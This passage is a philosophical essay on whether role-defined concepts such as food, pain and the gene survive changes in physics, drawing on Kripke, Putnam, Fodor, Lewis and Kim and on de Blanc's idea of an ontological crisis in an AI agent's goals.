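# Functional Kinds, Multiple Realizability and Robustness to Ontology Change

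## Why role-defined concepts might outlast a change in physics

Some concepts, such as "food", group things by what they do or are for, while others, such as "gold", group things by what they consist of. Chemists identify gold as the element with atomic number 79, which means that the nucleus of each gold atom contains 79 protons. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given in January 1970, Saul Kripke pointed out that the whole theory of protons and atomic numbers "could all turn out to be false", and that gold would then turn out not to have atomic number 79. Chemists would need a new account of what makes a thing gold, and some of the bars in bank vaults might not qualify. Nobody would need a new account of what makes a thing food, because bread would still feed people whatever it consists of.

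The contrast matters because people, and some machines, state their goals in concepts. An *ontology* is the set of entities, properties and states that an agent or a theory uses to describe the world. A shopkeeper's ontology contains customers, prices and tins of soup, while a chemist's contains atoms and bonds. An agent that replaces its ontology may find that a goal it stated in the old one is no longer well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis* and proposed a method for translating the goal. He imagined an artificial agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell which states of the world it should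 prefer. A human example from LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this vocabulary circulates, is a believer who loses faith in God and whose motives from the old view of life become obsolete or even nonsensical.

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a student fellowship paper about the concepts an advanced AI might form, Del Rivo distinguishes ontic shifts from ontological ones. In an ontic shift, someone starts or stops believing that a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido. In an ontological shift, someone stops believing in dogs altogether or radically revises what sort of thing a dog is. Only an ontological shift threatens a goal about dogs in general.

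### Kinds, roles and fillers

A *natural kind* is a class whose members belong together because of a shared underlying nature, as samples of gold do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts such classes with culinary vegetables and altars, which reflect human interests but are not arbitrary groupings. Natural kinds also support induction. Someone who measures the melting point of one piece of pure gold can expect the next piece to melt at the same temperature. Philosophers call a kind *projectible* when what one learns from some members carries over to others.

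A *functional kind* is a class whose members belong together because of what they do or are for, whatever they are made of. Mousetraps are the stock example. The *role* is the pattern of causes, effects or uses that a thing must fit to belong, which here is catching mice. The *realizer* is the particular thing that fills the role in a given case, such as a sprung bar, a glue board or a tall bucket. *Multiple realizability* is the possibility that physically different realizers fill the same role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the idea's fame to Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, who used it to argue that mental kinds such as pain are not identical to any one physical kind. But if mousetraps need not share any material, finding that one rusts is no guide to whether others will, so a functional kind may be less projectible than a natural one.

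Some classes depend even more directly on a purpose. In a *goal-derived category*, people group things because they serve a single goal, like things to eat on a diet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives a similar example, "footwear under $100", which reflects a shopper's budget and nothing important about shoes.

### How "gold" keeps hold of gold

English speakers in 1750 talked about water without knowing that it contained hydrogen and oxygen. Kripke and Putnam independently explained how they could still have been talking about H₂O. On their account, speakers attach a natural-kind word to samples, and the word refers to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that is. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical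 formula, abbreviated XYZ. An Earthling in 1750 and his double on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same thoughts, yet the Earthling's word "water" applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. Whether two liquids are the same liquid is a theoretical question that scientists may take a long time to settle. A substance's familiar marks only help people find it. Kripke argued that if an atmospheric illusion had made gold look yellow, it could prove to be blue and would still be gold. Iron pyrites has many of gold's marks but is not gold. A natural-kind word's *extension*, the set of things it applies to, therefore depends on facts that may be discovered only later.

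Most philosophers now accept at least part of this. "We're all externalists now", the philosopher Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025). Externalism is the view that what is in a speaker's head does not by itself settle what the speaker's words refer to. Philosophers agree less about what the two men had in common. The preprint *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that only Kripke took natural kinds to be divisions of nature independent of anyone's interests.

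If the account is right, "gold" survives changes in theory better than the opening contrast suggested. In *The Meaning of 'Meaning'*, Putnam (1975) held that the word and its Greek and Latin counterparts had kept roughly the same extension for two thousand years, despite enormous changes in the theory of metals. Archimedes might have mistaken a piece of metal for gold, but Putnam thought he would have conceded the error after seeing it behave differently from his other samples, for instance by separating into two metals when melted.

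New physics can still do more limited damage by showing that people misjudged particular samples, or that the samples never shared one nature. Jade, for example, turned out to be two minerals. Jadeite is a compound of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, but people went on calling both of them jade. Putnam allowed that when samples share only surface features, those features decide membership. Scientists can also abandon a kind entirely, as chemists did with the gas they called phlogisticated air after Lavoisier's revolution in chemistry.

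So a concept defined in terms of the theory under revision is more at risk than either "gold" or "food". For example, "the substance whose atoms have 79 protons" applies to nothing if there are no protons. De Blanc's agent had this kind of fragile goal because it measured success in atoms.

### The argument

The case for role concepts runs as follows.

1. A role concept applies to whatever fills the role.
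2. A new physics redescribes the things that fill the role but leaves their everyday causes and effects in place.
3. So the things that filled the role before the change still fill it afterwards.
4. So the concept still applies to the same things.

Step 2 is the best supported of these. Any new physics has to fit the evidence, which includes everyday effects, so a theory on which bread did not nourish anyone would fail. But this supports step 2 only for effects that people have already observed. Two things can behave alike in every situation anyone has tried and differ in the next, as with Archimedes' odd piece of metal.

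Multiple realizability supports step 1 but doesn't prove it. If a role-defined concept applies whether the thing filling the role is wood or steel, it plausibly also applies whether steel is ultimately made of particles or something stranger. But a concept can apply across all the materials that one physics recognises and still depend on that physics. For example, a nutritionist who defines food by the chemical energy it yields can count bread, rice and beans as food, but the definition still depends on chemistry.

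Step 1 also assumes that one can tell which concepts are role concepts, which is harder than it looks. People first picked out light as whatever enables them to see. Kripke asks us to imagine creatures to whom sound waves give visual impressions, and he judges that sound would still not be light. The role helped people identify light, but the word refers to the thing they identified. Putnam made the same point about artifacts, using Rogers Albritton's example in which pencils turn out, under the microscope, to be organisms with nerves and offspring. If that happened, people could say that pencils are organisms. But if our own pencils are ordinary artifacts, then lookalike organisms on Twin Earth are not pencils. Putnam concluded that "pencil" depends on the nature of local samples just as "water" and "gold" do.

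If Putnam is right, many words for useful objects are not role concepts in the sense that step 1 requires. But he weakened this objection by granting that speakers might use "pencil" either way, and by exempting words like "hunter", which means one who hunts and little else. "Shelter", for a thing that shelters, seems to be a word of that type. "Food" is probably close, since a paste of unknown chemistry that kept people alive and well would surely count as food. Putnam also allowed that someone who uses XYZ as water may call it water. It therefore seems better to ask whether a person is using a word for a role on a given occasion than to classify words permanently.

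### What the argument leaves unsaid

Even for a clear role concept, the steps depend on four unstated premises. One is that the words describing the role survive the change in physics. Food nourishes people, for example, and del Rivo worries about an AI that stops believing that human beings exist. An instruction to feed people would fail for that AI even though bread itself had not changed. Defining a concept by its role can therefore move the problem to the words that describe the role, and one then needs a separate reason to think that "person" or "nourish" will survive.

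Something must also still fill the role. Step 2 covers this for food, but not for roles that a theory introduced to explain something. For example, phlogiston was supposed to be the substance that leaves a body when it burns. That role is intelligible, but nothing fills it.

The agent also has to be able to recognise what fills the role. Few people who wear gold rings could test whether they are gold, and most people who eat mushrooms rely on someone who knows the species. Putnam called this reliance on experts the division of linguistic labour. If an agent had no such experts, and its food detector worked by counting molecules that the agent no longer believed in, it might not recognise a loaf of bread as food, even though its concept of food would still apply to the loaf.

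The remaining premise is that the goal behind the role stays fixed. If the shopper's budget rises from $100 to $150, the class of suitable footwear grows, though no shoe has changed and the shopper has learned nothing new about shoes. This is *goal reframing*, a change in the purpose that defines a concept rather than in beliefs about the things that serve it. Dependence on purpose makes "food" independent of atomic theory, but it makes the concept vulnerable to goal reframing. A goal can also reverse, split into several or dissolve, and continuity in physics prevents none of these changes.

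### Four things that may survive

"The concept survived" can mean several things, and an example that supports one of them may tell against another.

- The word may survive, as "jade" did when chemists found two minerals under it.
- The extension may survive, so that the concept picks out the same things as before. Putnam claimed this for "gold".
- The role may survive, whether or not the same things fill it. Catching mice remained the same job when glue boards joined sprung bars.
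- The concept may keep its power to guide action, so that an agent who has it still knows what to pursue or avoid.

A concept's word, extension, role and influence on action can easily change independently. A believer who has lost her faith can still point out every altar in the city and explain what people do there. She has kept the word, its extension and its role, but the concept no longer guides what she does. For an agent with goals, this influence on action matters most of the four. It is also the easiest to overlook, because losing it doesn't change the dictionary definition. An assessment of any case, from pain to land ownership, needs to cover all four.

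Del Rivo's paper sorts concepts into three classes. It predicts that empirical or perceptual concepts, such as tables, people and food, are unlikely to become alien as an AI grows more capable. Theoretical and mathematical concepts are very likely to become alien, because better ones keep replacing them. Del Rivo remarks that, compared with the ancient Greeks, we have new representations for fundamental physics but not so much for dogs. The third class is specialised concepts, which people invent for a purpose, like the pawn in chess, which can be any piece of wood that the players agree to treat as one. Del Rivo expects an AI to invent many of these in domains where humans have none.

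Del Rivo's argument is a student's reasoned conjecture, with no experiments behind it, and its claim about everyday concepts covers only an AI that has already learned to pick out the right things. It is interesting mainly because it reaches the expected conclusion, that the concept of food would last, for a reason unrelated to food's role. Del Rivo groups food with tables and people as things we perceive, and suggests that there may be no better way to predict what belongs to such a class than by the features humans already use. On this view, the concept of a dog is as safe as that of food, while the concepts that most plainly depend on a purpose, such as pawns, are a source of strangeness. Because food is both defined by its role and familiar from daily life, its durability can't show which property is responsible. Testing this requires concepts that have a role but aren't familiar from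 daily life, such as the gene and the ether.

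## Pain: one kind with many physical bases

Pain is as familiar as food, so it can't settle whether a concept lasts because of its role or because people meet examples of it every day. But philosophers worked out how to define something by its role largely by arguing about pain, and in doing so they also found the drawbacks of such definitions.

In the late 1950s Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart defended the view that pain is a state of the brain, much as water is H₂O. Putnam attacked this view in a 1967 paper that he later republished as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He allowed that such an identity could be true, since temperature may be molecular motion even though people can know that a stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist. But he thought the view was too ambitious, because its supporters had to find one physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in and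 that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share this state, and natural law would have to guarantee that any extraterrestrials that feel pain share it too.

Putnam granted that such a state might exist. Octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, and evolution might likewise have produced the same physical basis for pain all over the universe. But the brain-state theory covers every mental state, so one mental state with different physical bases in two species would refute it. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that someone could find an example, and suggested hunger in mammals and octopuses.

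Putnam proposed instead that pain is a *functional state*, defined by how an organism's inputs, inner states and behaviour are connected. A table can describe these connections by giving, for each combination of inner state and sensory input, the probability of every next state and every movement. An organism in pain receives certain inputs, normally from organs that signal damage, and those inputs rank very low in its preferences. The table doesn't specify what the inner states consist of. Putnam pointed out that a body with a soul could fit it, so a materialist who came to believe in souls could keep this account of pain unchanged.

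The account still depends partly on physics. Putnam took the physical make-up of the sense organs and the organs of movement as given, so a theory that did away with those would be a problem for the account. He also offered it as an empirical hypothesis about what pain is, not as a definition of the word. He later gave it up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he again argued from multiple realizability, this time that two creatures could share a mental state without being in the same computational state.

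### Money and the bridge to physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from pain to every science other than basic physics. He was attacking the belief that sciences such as economics and psychology must eventually reduce to physics. Reduction, as he described it, takes a law of the special science and connects it to a law of physics:

- S₁ → S₂ is the special science's law: situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂.
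- S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂ are *bridge laws*, which match each of its kinds with a physical kind.
- P₁ → P₂ is the physical law that explains the original one.

Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* illustrates the scheme with the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. The bridge laws match baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Chemistry then explains why the mixture bubbles.

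Fodor thought money was a counterexample to the scheme. Gresham's law holds, roughly, that when two kinds of money have the same official value, people spend the worse one and hoard the better. If true, it is a law about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physicist could describe each exchange, but a physical description of them all would be a long list joined by "or". A bridge law would also have to cover every system of money that people could have invented. Fodor allowed that all these exchanges might share a physical kind, but said this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

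Fodor proposed a looser connection, in which S₁ corresponds to P₁ or P₂ or any of a long list of physical kinds. The list as a whole need not be a kind, and a statement about it need not be a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but Fodor denied that there is a further law that sunlight-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat. Each monetary exchange is a physical event, but physics has no single category that matches "monetary exchange".

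The looser scheme also explains why economic and psychological laws have exceptions. An item on the list may obey the laws of physics and still not produce the usual effect.

Fodor was writing about reduction, but his scheme also indicates what a revision of physics would change. Physicists who replaced P₁ and P₂ would have to rewrite the bridge statements, but people would still hoard the better coins.

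### Lewis's recipe

David Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) gives a method for defining a word by a role without naming what fills the role, which Putnam's table and Fodor's scheme do not. The method builds on a device of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis imagined a detective who reconstructs a crime by describing what X, Y and Z did. His listeners can follow the story without knowing who X, Y and Z are. The detective could have begun "There exist X, Y and Z such that..." and explained just as much. The listeners may learn later that X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

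The method works on pain in the same way. A toy theory might run:

1. *Write the theory.* Injury causes pain, pain causes distress, and distress makes the creature cry out and guard the injured part.
2. *Replace "pain" with a variable.* Injury causes x, x causes distress, and distress makes the creature cry out and guard the injured part.
3. *Say that something fits.* There is a state x such that injury causes x, x causes distress, and distress makes the creature cry out and guard the injured part.
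4. *Attach the name.* Pain is the state that does this.

The sentence in step 3 is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. Suppose neurologists identify x with the firing of C-fibres, a type of thin nerve fibre. T(x) stands for everything the toy theory claims about x, and C stands for C-fibre firing. The neurologists believe T(C), which entails the Ramsey sentence, that there is an x such that T(x). Years later they discover that a different process, B, plays the role they had attributed to C-fibre firing. T(C) is false and T(B) is true, but T(B) entails the same Ramsey sentence, so that sentence was true all along. The derivation uses no fact about C or B except that it fits the theory, so B could belong to a physics that nobody has thought of yet.

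A theory's Ramsey sentence is false if nothing fits the theory's description, as with phlogiston, but it can still be true if the theory contains small mistakes. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis describes it as saying that something does what the theory claims "or near enough". For example, a few stoics who never cry out wouldn't show that there is no such thing as pain.

"Distress" is also a mental word, so a second variable can replace it: there are states x and y such that injury causes x, x causes y, and y makes the creature cry out and guard the injured part. The definition still contains "injury" and "cry out", and it depends on them as the definition of "food" depends on "nourish".

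Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, noted that if mental states are defined by a theory of a creature's whole psychology, humans and Martians cannot share any of them unless the same psychology is true of both. The toy theory is too permissive, since a simple robot with a damage alarm might satisfy it, and few people would say that the robot was in pain.

Step 4 also assumes, by using the word "the", that a single state does the job. That is false if one state does it in humans and another in octopuses. Lewis addressed this in his 1969 review of the book that contained Putnam's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared pain to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if one is about this week and the other about last week. In the same way, pain can be C-fibre firing in humans and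 something else in molluscs. The encyclopedia's article *David Lewis* credits him with reconciling functionalism and the identity theory, which had looked like rivals. The role fixes what "pain" means, and a physical state fills that role in each population.

Lewis later added a Martian whose pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet, and a human madman whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects. The Martian's state plays the causal role of pain in Martians. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays that role in humans generally. Defining pain purely by its causal role would exclude him. But if he counts as being in pain, nobody could tell that he was without knowing which state plays the role in other people, and neurologists can be wrong about that.

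Critics complained that Lewis had left human pain and dog pain with nothing in common. *Reduce Them All* (Pober 2022) makes the same complaint against several views of this type, arguing that a theory of pain must identify what all pains share. Kim's answer to the complaint was that all pains share the same role, and that a functionalist can't consistently ask for more. His answer seems right for a concept meant to survive changes in physics, because physicists could revise their account of any deeper common nature.

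### Many realizers, or one uncertain realizer

Putnam and Fodor claimed that a single kind has many different realizers. This differs from the claim that a kind would remain the same kind if our theory of its realizer proved false. Only the second claim is about ontology change, and it could be true of a kind with just one realizer.

In Lewis's detective example, if only one person committed the murder, "the murderer" has a single realizer. The detective can still discover that he suspected the wrong man without changing what he means by "the murderer". Biologists were in a similar position when they studied genes before they knew what genes were made of, a history the philosopher Philip Kitcher has examined. Spacetime functionalists apply the same method to space and time.

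A kind can have several realizers and still depend entirely on one theory. For a nutritionist who defines food by chemical energy, bread and beans are both food, but the definition depends on chemistry. Pain might depend on one theory in the same way. Octopuses and humans have different nervous systems, but the same chemistry describes both, and a revision of that chemistry would affect both at once. So the existence of many realizers doesn't prove that pain would survive the revision.

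If zoologists call an octopus's state pain before they know how its nerves work, then a particular arrangement of nerves is probably not part of what they mean by the word. This is evidence only that the meaning doesn't depend on the differences people have already encountered. Imaginary cases cover a wider range: Fodor argued that automata with no neurons could have a psychology, and Putnam considered a body with a soul, which isn't purely physical. But those cases rest on judgements about what people would say, and people might judge differently if they met the automaton.

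Comparing animals by function also risks circularity. Putnam remarked that we wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed at drinking. Observers who identify thirst by behaviour are therefore bound to find a rough similarity of function among thirsty animals. They learn something useful here about their own criterion, but less about the animals than it may seem.

### Jade, ravens and the science of pain

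Kim accepted that pain has many physical bases and used this to argue against Fodor, beginning with the example of jade. Suppose that millions of green samples support the generalisation that jade is green, but every sample turns out to be jadeite. The samples are no evidence about nephrite, the other mineral called jade. "Jade is green" therefore combines a well-supported generalisation about jadeite with an untested one about nephrite, so jade is not projectible in the way that gold is.

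Ignoring this would let observations of one kind of thing support claims about another kind that nobody had examined. Black ravens support the claim that all ravens are black, and they are also instances of the claim that all ravens and swans are black. If they supported that second claim too, they would support its consequence that all swans are black, even though nobody had looked at a swan. Kim accepted some categories that can be described with an "or". For example, every emerald is either African or not, but observations of African emeralds still support claims about the others because all emeralds are alike in the relevant ways.

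He then applied the point to pain. If psychologists established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, the pattern would hold because of how human brains are wired. It would give no reason to expect the same of Martians, who are wired differently. Kim concluded that there could be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptile pain but no general theory of pain, just as there is no science of jade. Millikan similarly concludes that if mental terms name multiply realized functional properties, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are different sciences.

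Fodor had anticipated part of this. He pointed out that even physically different things share indefinitely many properties, and he saw no reason why some of those properties shouldn't support laws. Kim thought this left a puzzle, because if pain just is the property of having one of the listed physical states, it is hard to see how pain can support laws when the list cannot. He added a principle of causal inheritance, on which each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. He inferred that instances with different realizers belong to different scientific kinds. McClamrock rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed* and calls the step after causal inheritance the most pivotal and most disputable in the argument.

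This argument can be disputed. Copper and silver differ in many of their powers, but both conduct electricity, and an engineer can generalise about conductors. To generalise about a kind, we need a reason to expect its realizers to be alike in the relevant respect. Money meets this condition, because people accept shells and banknotes for much the same reason, namely that they expect others to accept them. Humans and reptiles have a common ancestry, which is some reason to expect their pains to be alike. We would have neither kind of reason with Martians, so Kim's caution seems justified there.

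Even so, Kim's argument does little harm to the concept of pain. He distinguished concepts from kinds in nature, and allowed that speakers share criteria for "pain" that may well be mostly functional. On his view, those criteria could remain in use even if no single property in the world corresponds to them. He thereby concedes the main point for robustness to ontology change, but he questions how much anyone can learn by studying the things that meet the criteria.

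### Corkscrews and rewired ferrets

Lawrence Shapiro doubted that multiple realization was as interesting as its defenders thought, and in 2000 he posed a dilemma, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ in material, but not in anything that matters to pulling corks, so they count as only one realizer in the sense that matters. If two devices do differ in how they work, they share few laws beyond "numbingly dull" ones, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice, so the kind they belong to is hardly worth having as a scientific kind.

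Kenneth Aizawa replied with cases in which differences compensate for one another. For example, if an engineer doubles both the length and the cross-sectional area of a copper wire, its resistance stays the same because the two changes have opposite effects. The original and altered wires obey the same law relating voltage to current, and that law is not dull. Carl Gillett separately objected that Shapiro had assumed that a property and its realizers must belong to the same object, whereas scientists often explain a property of a whole by the properties of its parts.

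Shapiro's dilemma is less troubling for ontology change than for Fodor's philosophy of science. Pober describes two watches whose gears are arranged identically, but are brass in one and aluminium in the other, and notes that a watchmaker could swap gears between them. Suppose a new physics changes our account of brass, but the gears still turn as before. Shapiro could rightly say that this isn't a new way of realizing a watch, but the object would still be a watch.

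Other critics asked how much multiple realization there is. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that neuroscientists successfully study vision in monkeys to understand it in humans, which would be strange if the same mental function had a quite different basis in each species. They suspected that philosophers had used a double standard, describing mental states so coarsely that an octopus and a human could share one, and brain states so finely that hardly any two creatures could. Aizawa answered that neuroscientists can learn from comparing brains without assuming that they are alike. Carrie Figdor cited imaging studies in which different brain areas become active when different people do the same task, or even when one person repeats it.

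Thomas Polger and Shapiro made the fullest case in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They held that multiple realization requires two systems to perform the same function in relevantly different ways, with the differences contributing to the sameness of the function. They accepted camera eyes and compound eyes as an example but rejected a well-known experiment on ferrets, in which researchers rerouted signals from the animals' eyes during development to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but they did worse than normal ferrets on visual tests, so Polger and Shapiro denied that the rewired tissue performed the same function. They concluded that multiple realization occurs, but not widely enough to favour functionalism over an identity theory.

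Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that Polger and Shapiro's test would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which an organism maintains a function even though the mechanism behind it has changed. Umut Baysan complained that they had neglected realizers that are possible but not actual. Polger and Shapiro replied that claims about possibility also need evidence, and that the best evidence would be widespread actual cases.

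If they are right about the facts, the argument from many realizers loses much of its support, but Lewis's recipe does not. The Ramsey sentence for pain stays true through a change of realizer even if every creature that has ever felt pain had the same one. But it becomes harder to tell whether ordinary speakers follow the recipe, because when role and mechanism always occur together, we can't tell from usage which of them a word tracks. "Pain" might then behave like "gold". The word would be just as well protected, but it might not apply to a creature with an unfamiliar mechanism.

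### The price of indifference

Temperature shows the advantage of defining a concept by its role rather than by what realizes it. In a gas, temperature is the average energy of moving molecules. Physicists give a different account for solids, where molecules can only vibrate in place, and even a vacuum has a temperature although it contains no molecules. De Blanc's agent lost its goal because it had defined temperature in terms of atoms. An agent that understood temperature as whatever makes heat flow from one body to another would have had a better chance of keeping its goal.

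But studying one realizer of a kind may reveal little about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Colin Klein's example of brittleness, which steel and glass can share. Materials scientists know a great deal about brittle steel, but few of their discoveries apply to brittle glass.

Learning that pain has a different physical basis than we thought would undermine some of our knowledge about treating it. Doctors might relieve pain with a drug that they believe works by quieting C-fibres, then learn that process B was responsible for the pain instead. They would still know which patients to treat and what counts as success, but not why the drug works or how to design a better one. The concept of pain would still define their goal, but most of what they knew about reaching it concerned the realizer.

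A vet treating an injured octopus faces the same problem, even without any change in physics. The role of pain gives her reason to expect that the animal will guard its wound and avoid whatever hurt it, but not that morphine will help. Adding "morphine relieves it" to her definition of pain would make the concept more informative, but it might then not apply to the octopus.

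## The gene: defined by its role before its material was known

When the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, nobody had knowingly come across one, whereas everyone has felt pain. The gene is therefore a better test than pain of whether a role can keep a concept stable while people change their minds about what fills that role.

Johannsen took the word "gene" from the last syllable of "pangen", Hugo de Vries's name for the inherited particles in an 1889 theory, but he did not keep the theory. *100 years of the theory of the gene* traces "pangen" to Darwin's hypothesis of pangenesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, Johannsen wanted his word to express only the idea that "something" in the gametes, the egg and sperm cells, helps to determine a property of the developing organism. In a passage that *Queer Genes* quotes in translation,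 he called the word "completely free from any hypothesis".

That was an exaggeration. In the fuller translation at Today in Science History, he also says that these somethings are separable and therefore independent of one another. He left open what genes are made of, but he had already made a claim about their role, and most of the concept's later problems began with it.

Geneticists could study genes only by crossing organisms and counting the offspring, as Gregor Mendel had done with peas in the 1860s. Suppose a plant has version A of a gene from one parent and version a from the other, and each gamete is equally likely to receive either. If the plant fertilises itself, its offspring will be AA, Aa, aA and aa in roughly equal numbers. If a single A is enough to make peas yellow, yellow peas will outnumber green ones by three to one. If a second pair, B and b, behaves the same way and is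 inherited independently, 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the offspring will show both the A trait and the B trait, and the full ratio will be 9:3:3:1.

In *Some Remarks About Units in Heredity* (1923), Johannsen pointed out how little such ratios reveal. A ratio of 3:1 indicates one point of difference between the parents, and 9:3:3:1 indicates two. "We have only seen Differences", he wrote. He wondered whether Mendel's units were anything more than local disturbances in the chromosomes. He also suspected that most of an organism's heredity was a "great central something" that no cross had yet divided. He thought a fruit fly would still be a fruit fly even if it lost all the genes it needed for a normal life.

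Thomas Hunt Morgan, who won the 1933 Nobel Prize for his research on fruit flies, noted in his Nobel lecture that geneticists disagreed about whether genes were "real or purely fictitious". As The Philosophers' Magazine reports, he added that the disagreement made no difference to their experiments. Morgan had found traits that flies inherited together more than half the time but not always. He inferred that the genes for these traits sat on the same chromosome, and that matching chromosomes sometimes exchange segments. The further apart two genes lie, the more often an exchange separates them, so geneticists can map genes without any chemistry by counting offspring with new combinations of traits. If 100 of 1,000 offspring have a new combination of two traits, the genes are ten units apart on the map.

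### From protein to DNA

Chromosomes contain both protein and DNA. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, note that biologists soon traced the hereditary factors to chromosomes but disputed until the middle of the century which of the two was the hereditary material. Many favoured protein because proteins vary enormously, while DNA seemed too monotonous to account for heredity. DNA has only four kinds of base, the chemical units that distinguish one stretch from another.

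Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published the first strong evidence that genes are made of DNA in 1944. They worked with two strains of pneumococci, bacteria that can cause pneumonia. The smooth strain had a sugary capsule and was dangerous, while the rough strain had no capsule and was harmless. Earlier work had shown that something from dead smooth bacteria could turn living rough ones smooth. Avery's group purified an extract of dead smooth bacteria until it was almost entirely DNA, and it still transformed rough cells, whose descendants kept the capsule. Enzymes that digest protein or RNA did not stop the transformation, but enzyme preparations that break down DNA did. Sceptics replied that a trace of protein might have survived the purification.

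In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase studied the question using a virus that infects bacteria and consists of DNA in a protein coat. Its protein contains sulphur but its DNA does not, and nearly all its phosphorus is in the DNA. They grew some viruses with radioactive sulphur and others with radioactive phosphorus, let them infect bacteria, and used a blender to shake off whatever clung to the outside of the cells. Most of the sulphur came off, while most of the phosphorus stayed with the bacteria, which then produced new viruses. These contained about 30 per cent of the original phosphorus and less than 1 per cent of the sulphur. The separation wasn't perfect, and Hershey and Chase thought it too early to identify the genetic material chemically. But in 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed a structure for DNA that showed how a cell could copy it. Each of the two strands determines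 the other, because the base A always pairs with T, and G with C.

Biologists who had expected the gene to be protein had to change their minds about what filled the role, but the results of breeding experiments still stood. In Lewis's terms, T(protein) was false and T(DNA) was true, but both entail that something in the chromosomes does what genes do.

Once biologists knew that genes were made of DNA, they corrected one part of the role they had given them. Hermann Muller, who had shown that X-rays cause mutations, believed that genes reproduce themselves. DNA is the template for its own copies, but enzymes copy it. Nothing in a cell fits Muller's description exactly, but DNA came close enough that biologists kept talking about genes.

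### Independent assortment without molecules

Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, asked whether molecular biology had reduced classical genetics, in the sense of reduction that Fodor had attacked. He argued that no bridge law could match "gene" with a molecular description M. M cannot be a length, because for any gene there are equally long stretches of DNA that are not genes. M also cannot be "a stretch between a start signal and a stop signal", because some genes are not transcribed into RNA, such as the operator in bacteria, where a protein attaches to switch off neighbouring genes. A list of every actual gene's structure would omit genes that could have arisen but never did. "Consists of DNA or RNA" is true of all genes, but also of many things that are not genes.

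Kitcher thought that even with a bridge law, adding molecular detail would not improve the explanation of Mendel's second law. The law predicts that an organism with both A and a, and both B and b, will produce the gametes AB, Ab, aB and ab equally often. This is because matching chromosomes line up in pairs before a cell divides to form gametes, and each gamete receives one member of every pair. If the two genes are on different pairs, receiving A has no effect on the chance of receiving B, so the probability of AB is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

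Kitcher used the term *PS-process* for any process in which a force separates paired things so that each descendant gets one. The calculation would be the same whether the force was electromagnetic, nuclear or gravitational. A derivation from chemistry would obscure the relevant fact with detail. Kitcher wrote that to explain independent assortment, "we do not need to know what the chromosomes are made of".

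In a footnote he observed that PS-processes could occur even in a world without molecules, where all matter was continuous. He did not base his argument on this, because a reductionist could answer that every actual PS-process involves molecules, and that the actual ones might share a molecular description. But the footnote's point is the one that matters if physics is revised. If physicists concluded that molecules do not exist, chromosomes would still pair and separate, and the four kinds of gamete would still be equally common.

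Mendel's law fails for genes that lie close together on one chromosome. The related rule that A and a have equal chances of being passed on fails for the t-allele in house mice, because males with one copy pass it to 95 per cent of their sperm. Kitcher thought that geneticists after Morgan hardly needed the law, even in an amended form, because they could work out each case by following the chromosomes. Their method therefore lasted better than the generalisation they started from. Facts about inheritance, rather than the discovery that genes consist of DNA, limited that generalisation.

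Kenneth Waters thought that Kitcher and others had underestimated molecular biology. In *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*, Waters (1990) defended the view that it explains what classical geneticists observed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reply relies on the fact that both sciences use genes to explain differences between organisms, not the presence of a trait. Many genes contribute to the red of a fruit fly's eye, but a change in one of them can make the difference between red and white. Molecular biologists can locate the change in the DNA and show that the white-eyed fly lacks a working protein that brings pigment ingredients into its eye cells. Morgan could predict which flies would have white eyes, but he could not have given this explanation. Sober (1999), who criticised the use of multiple realizability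 against reductionism in general, found that his objections had much in common with those of Waters.

Waters seems right that molecular biology explains a great deal that classical genetics left open, but this doesn't undermine Kitcher's point about assortment. The added explanation is also more vulnerable to revision, because the account of the missing protein depends on chemistry. A revision of chemical theory could undermine that account while the ratio of red-eyed to white-eyed flies stayed the same.

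### Benzer takes the unit apart

Until the 1940s geneticists had little reason to ask which part of the gene's role they cared about most, because the classical view, as Portin describes it, treated the gene as the smallest unit of transmission, recombination, mutation and function. Morgan had used recombination, the exchange of segments, to make his maps.

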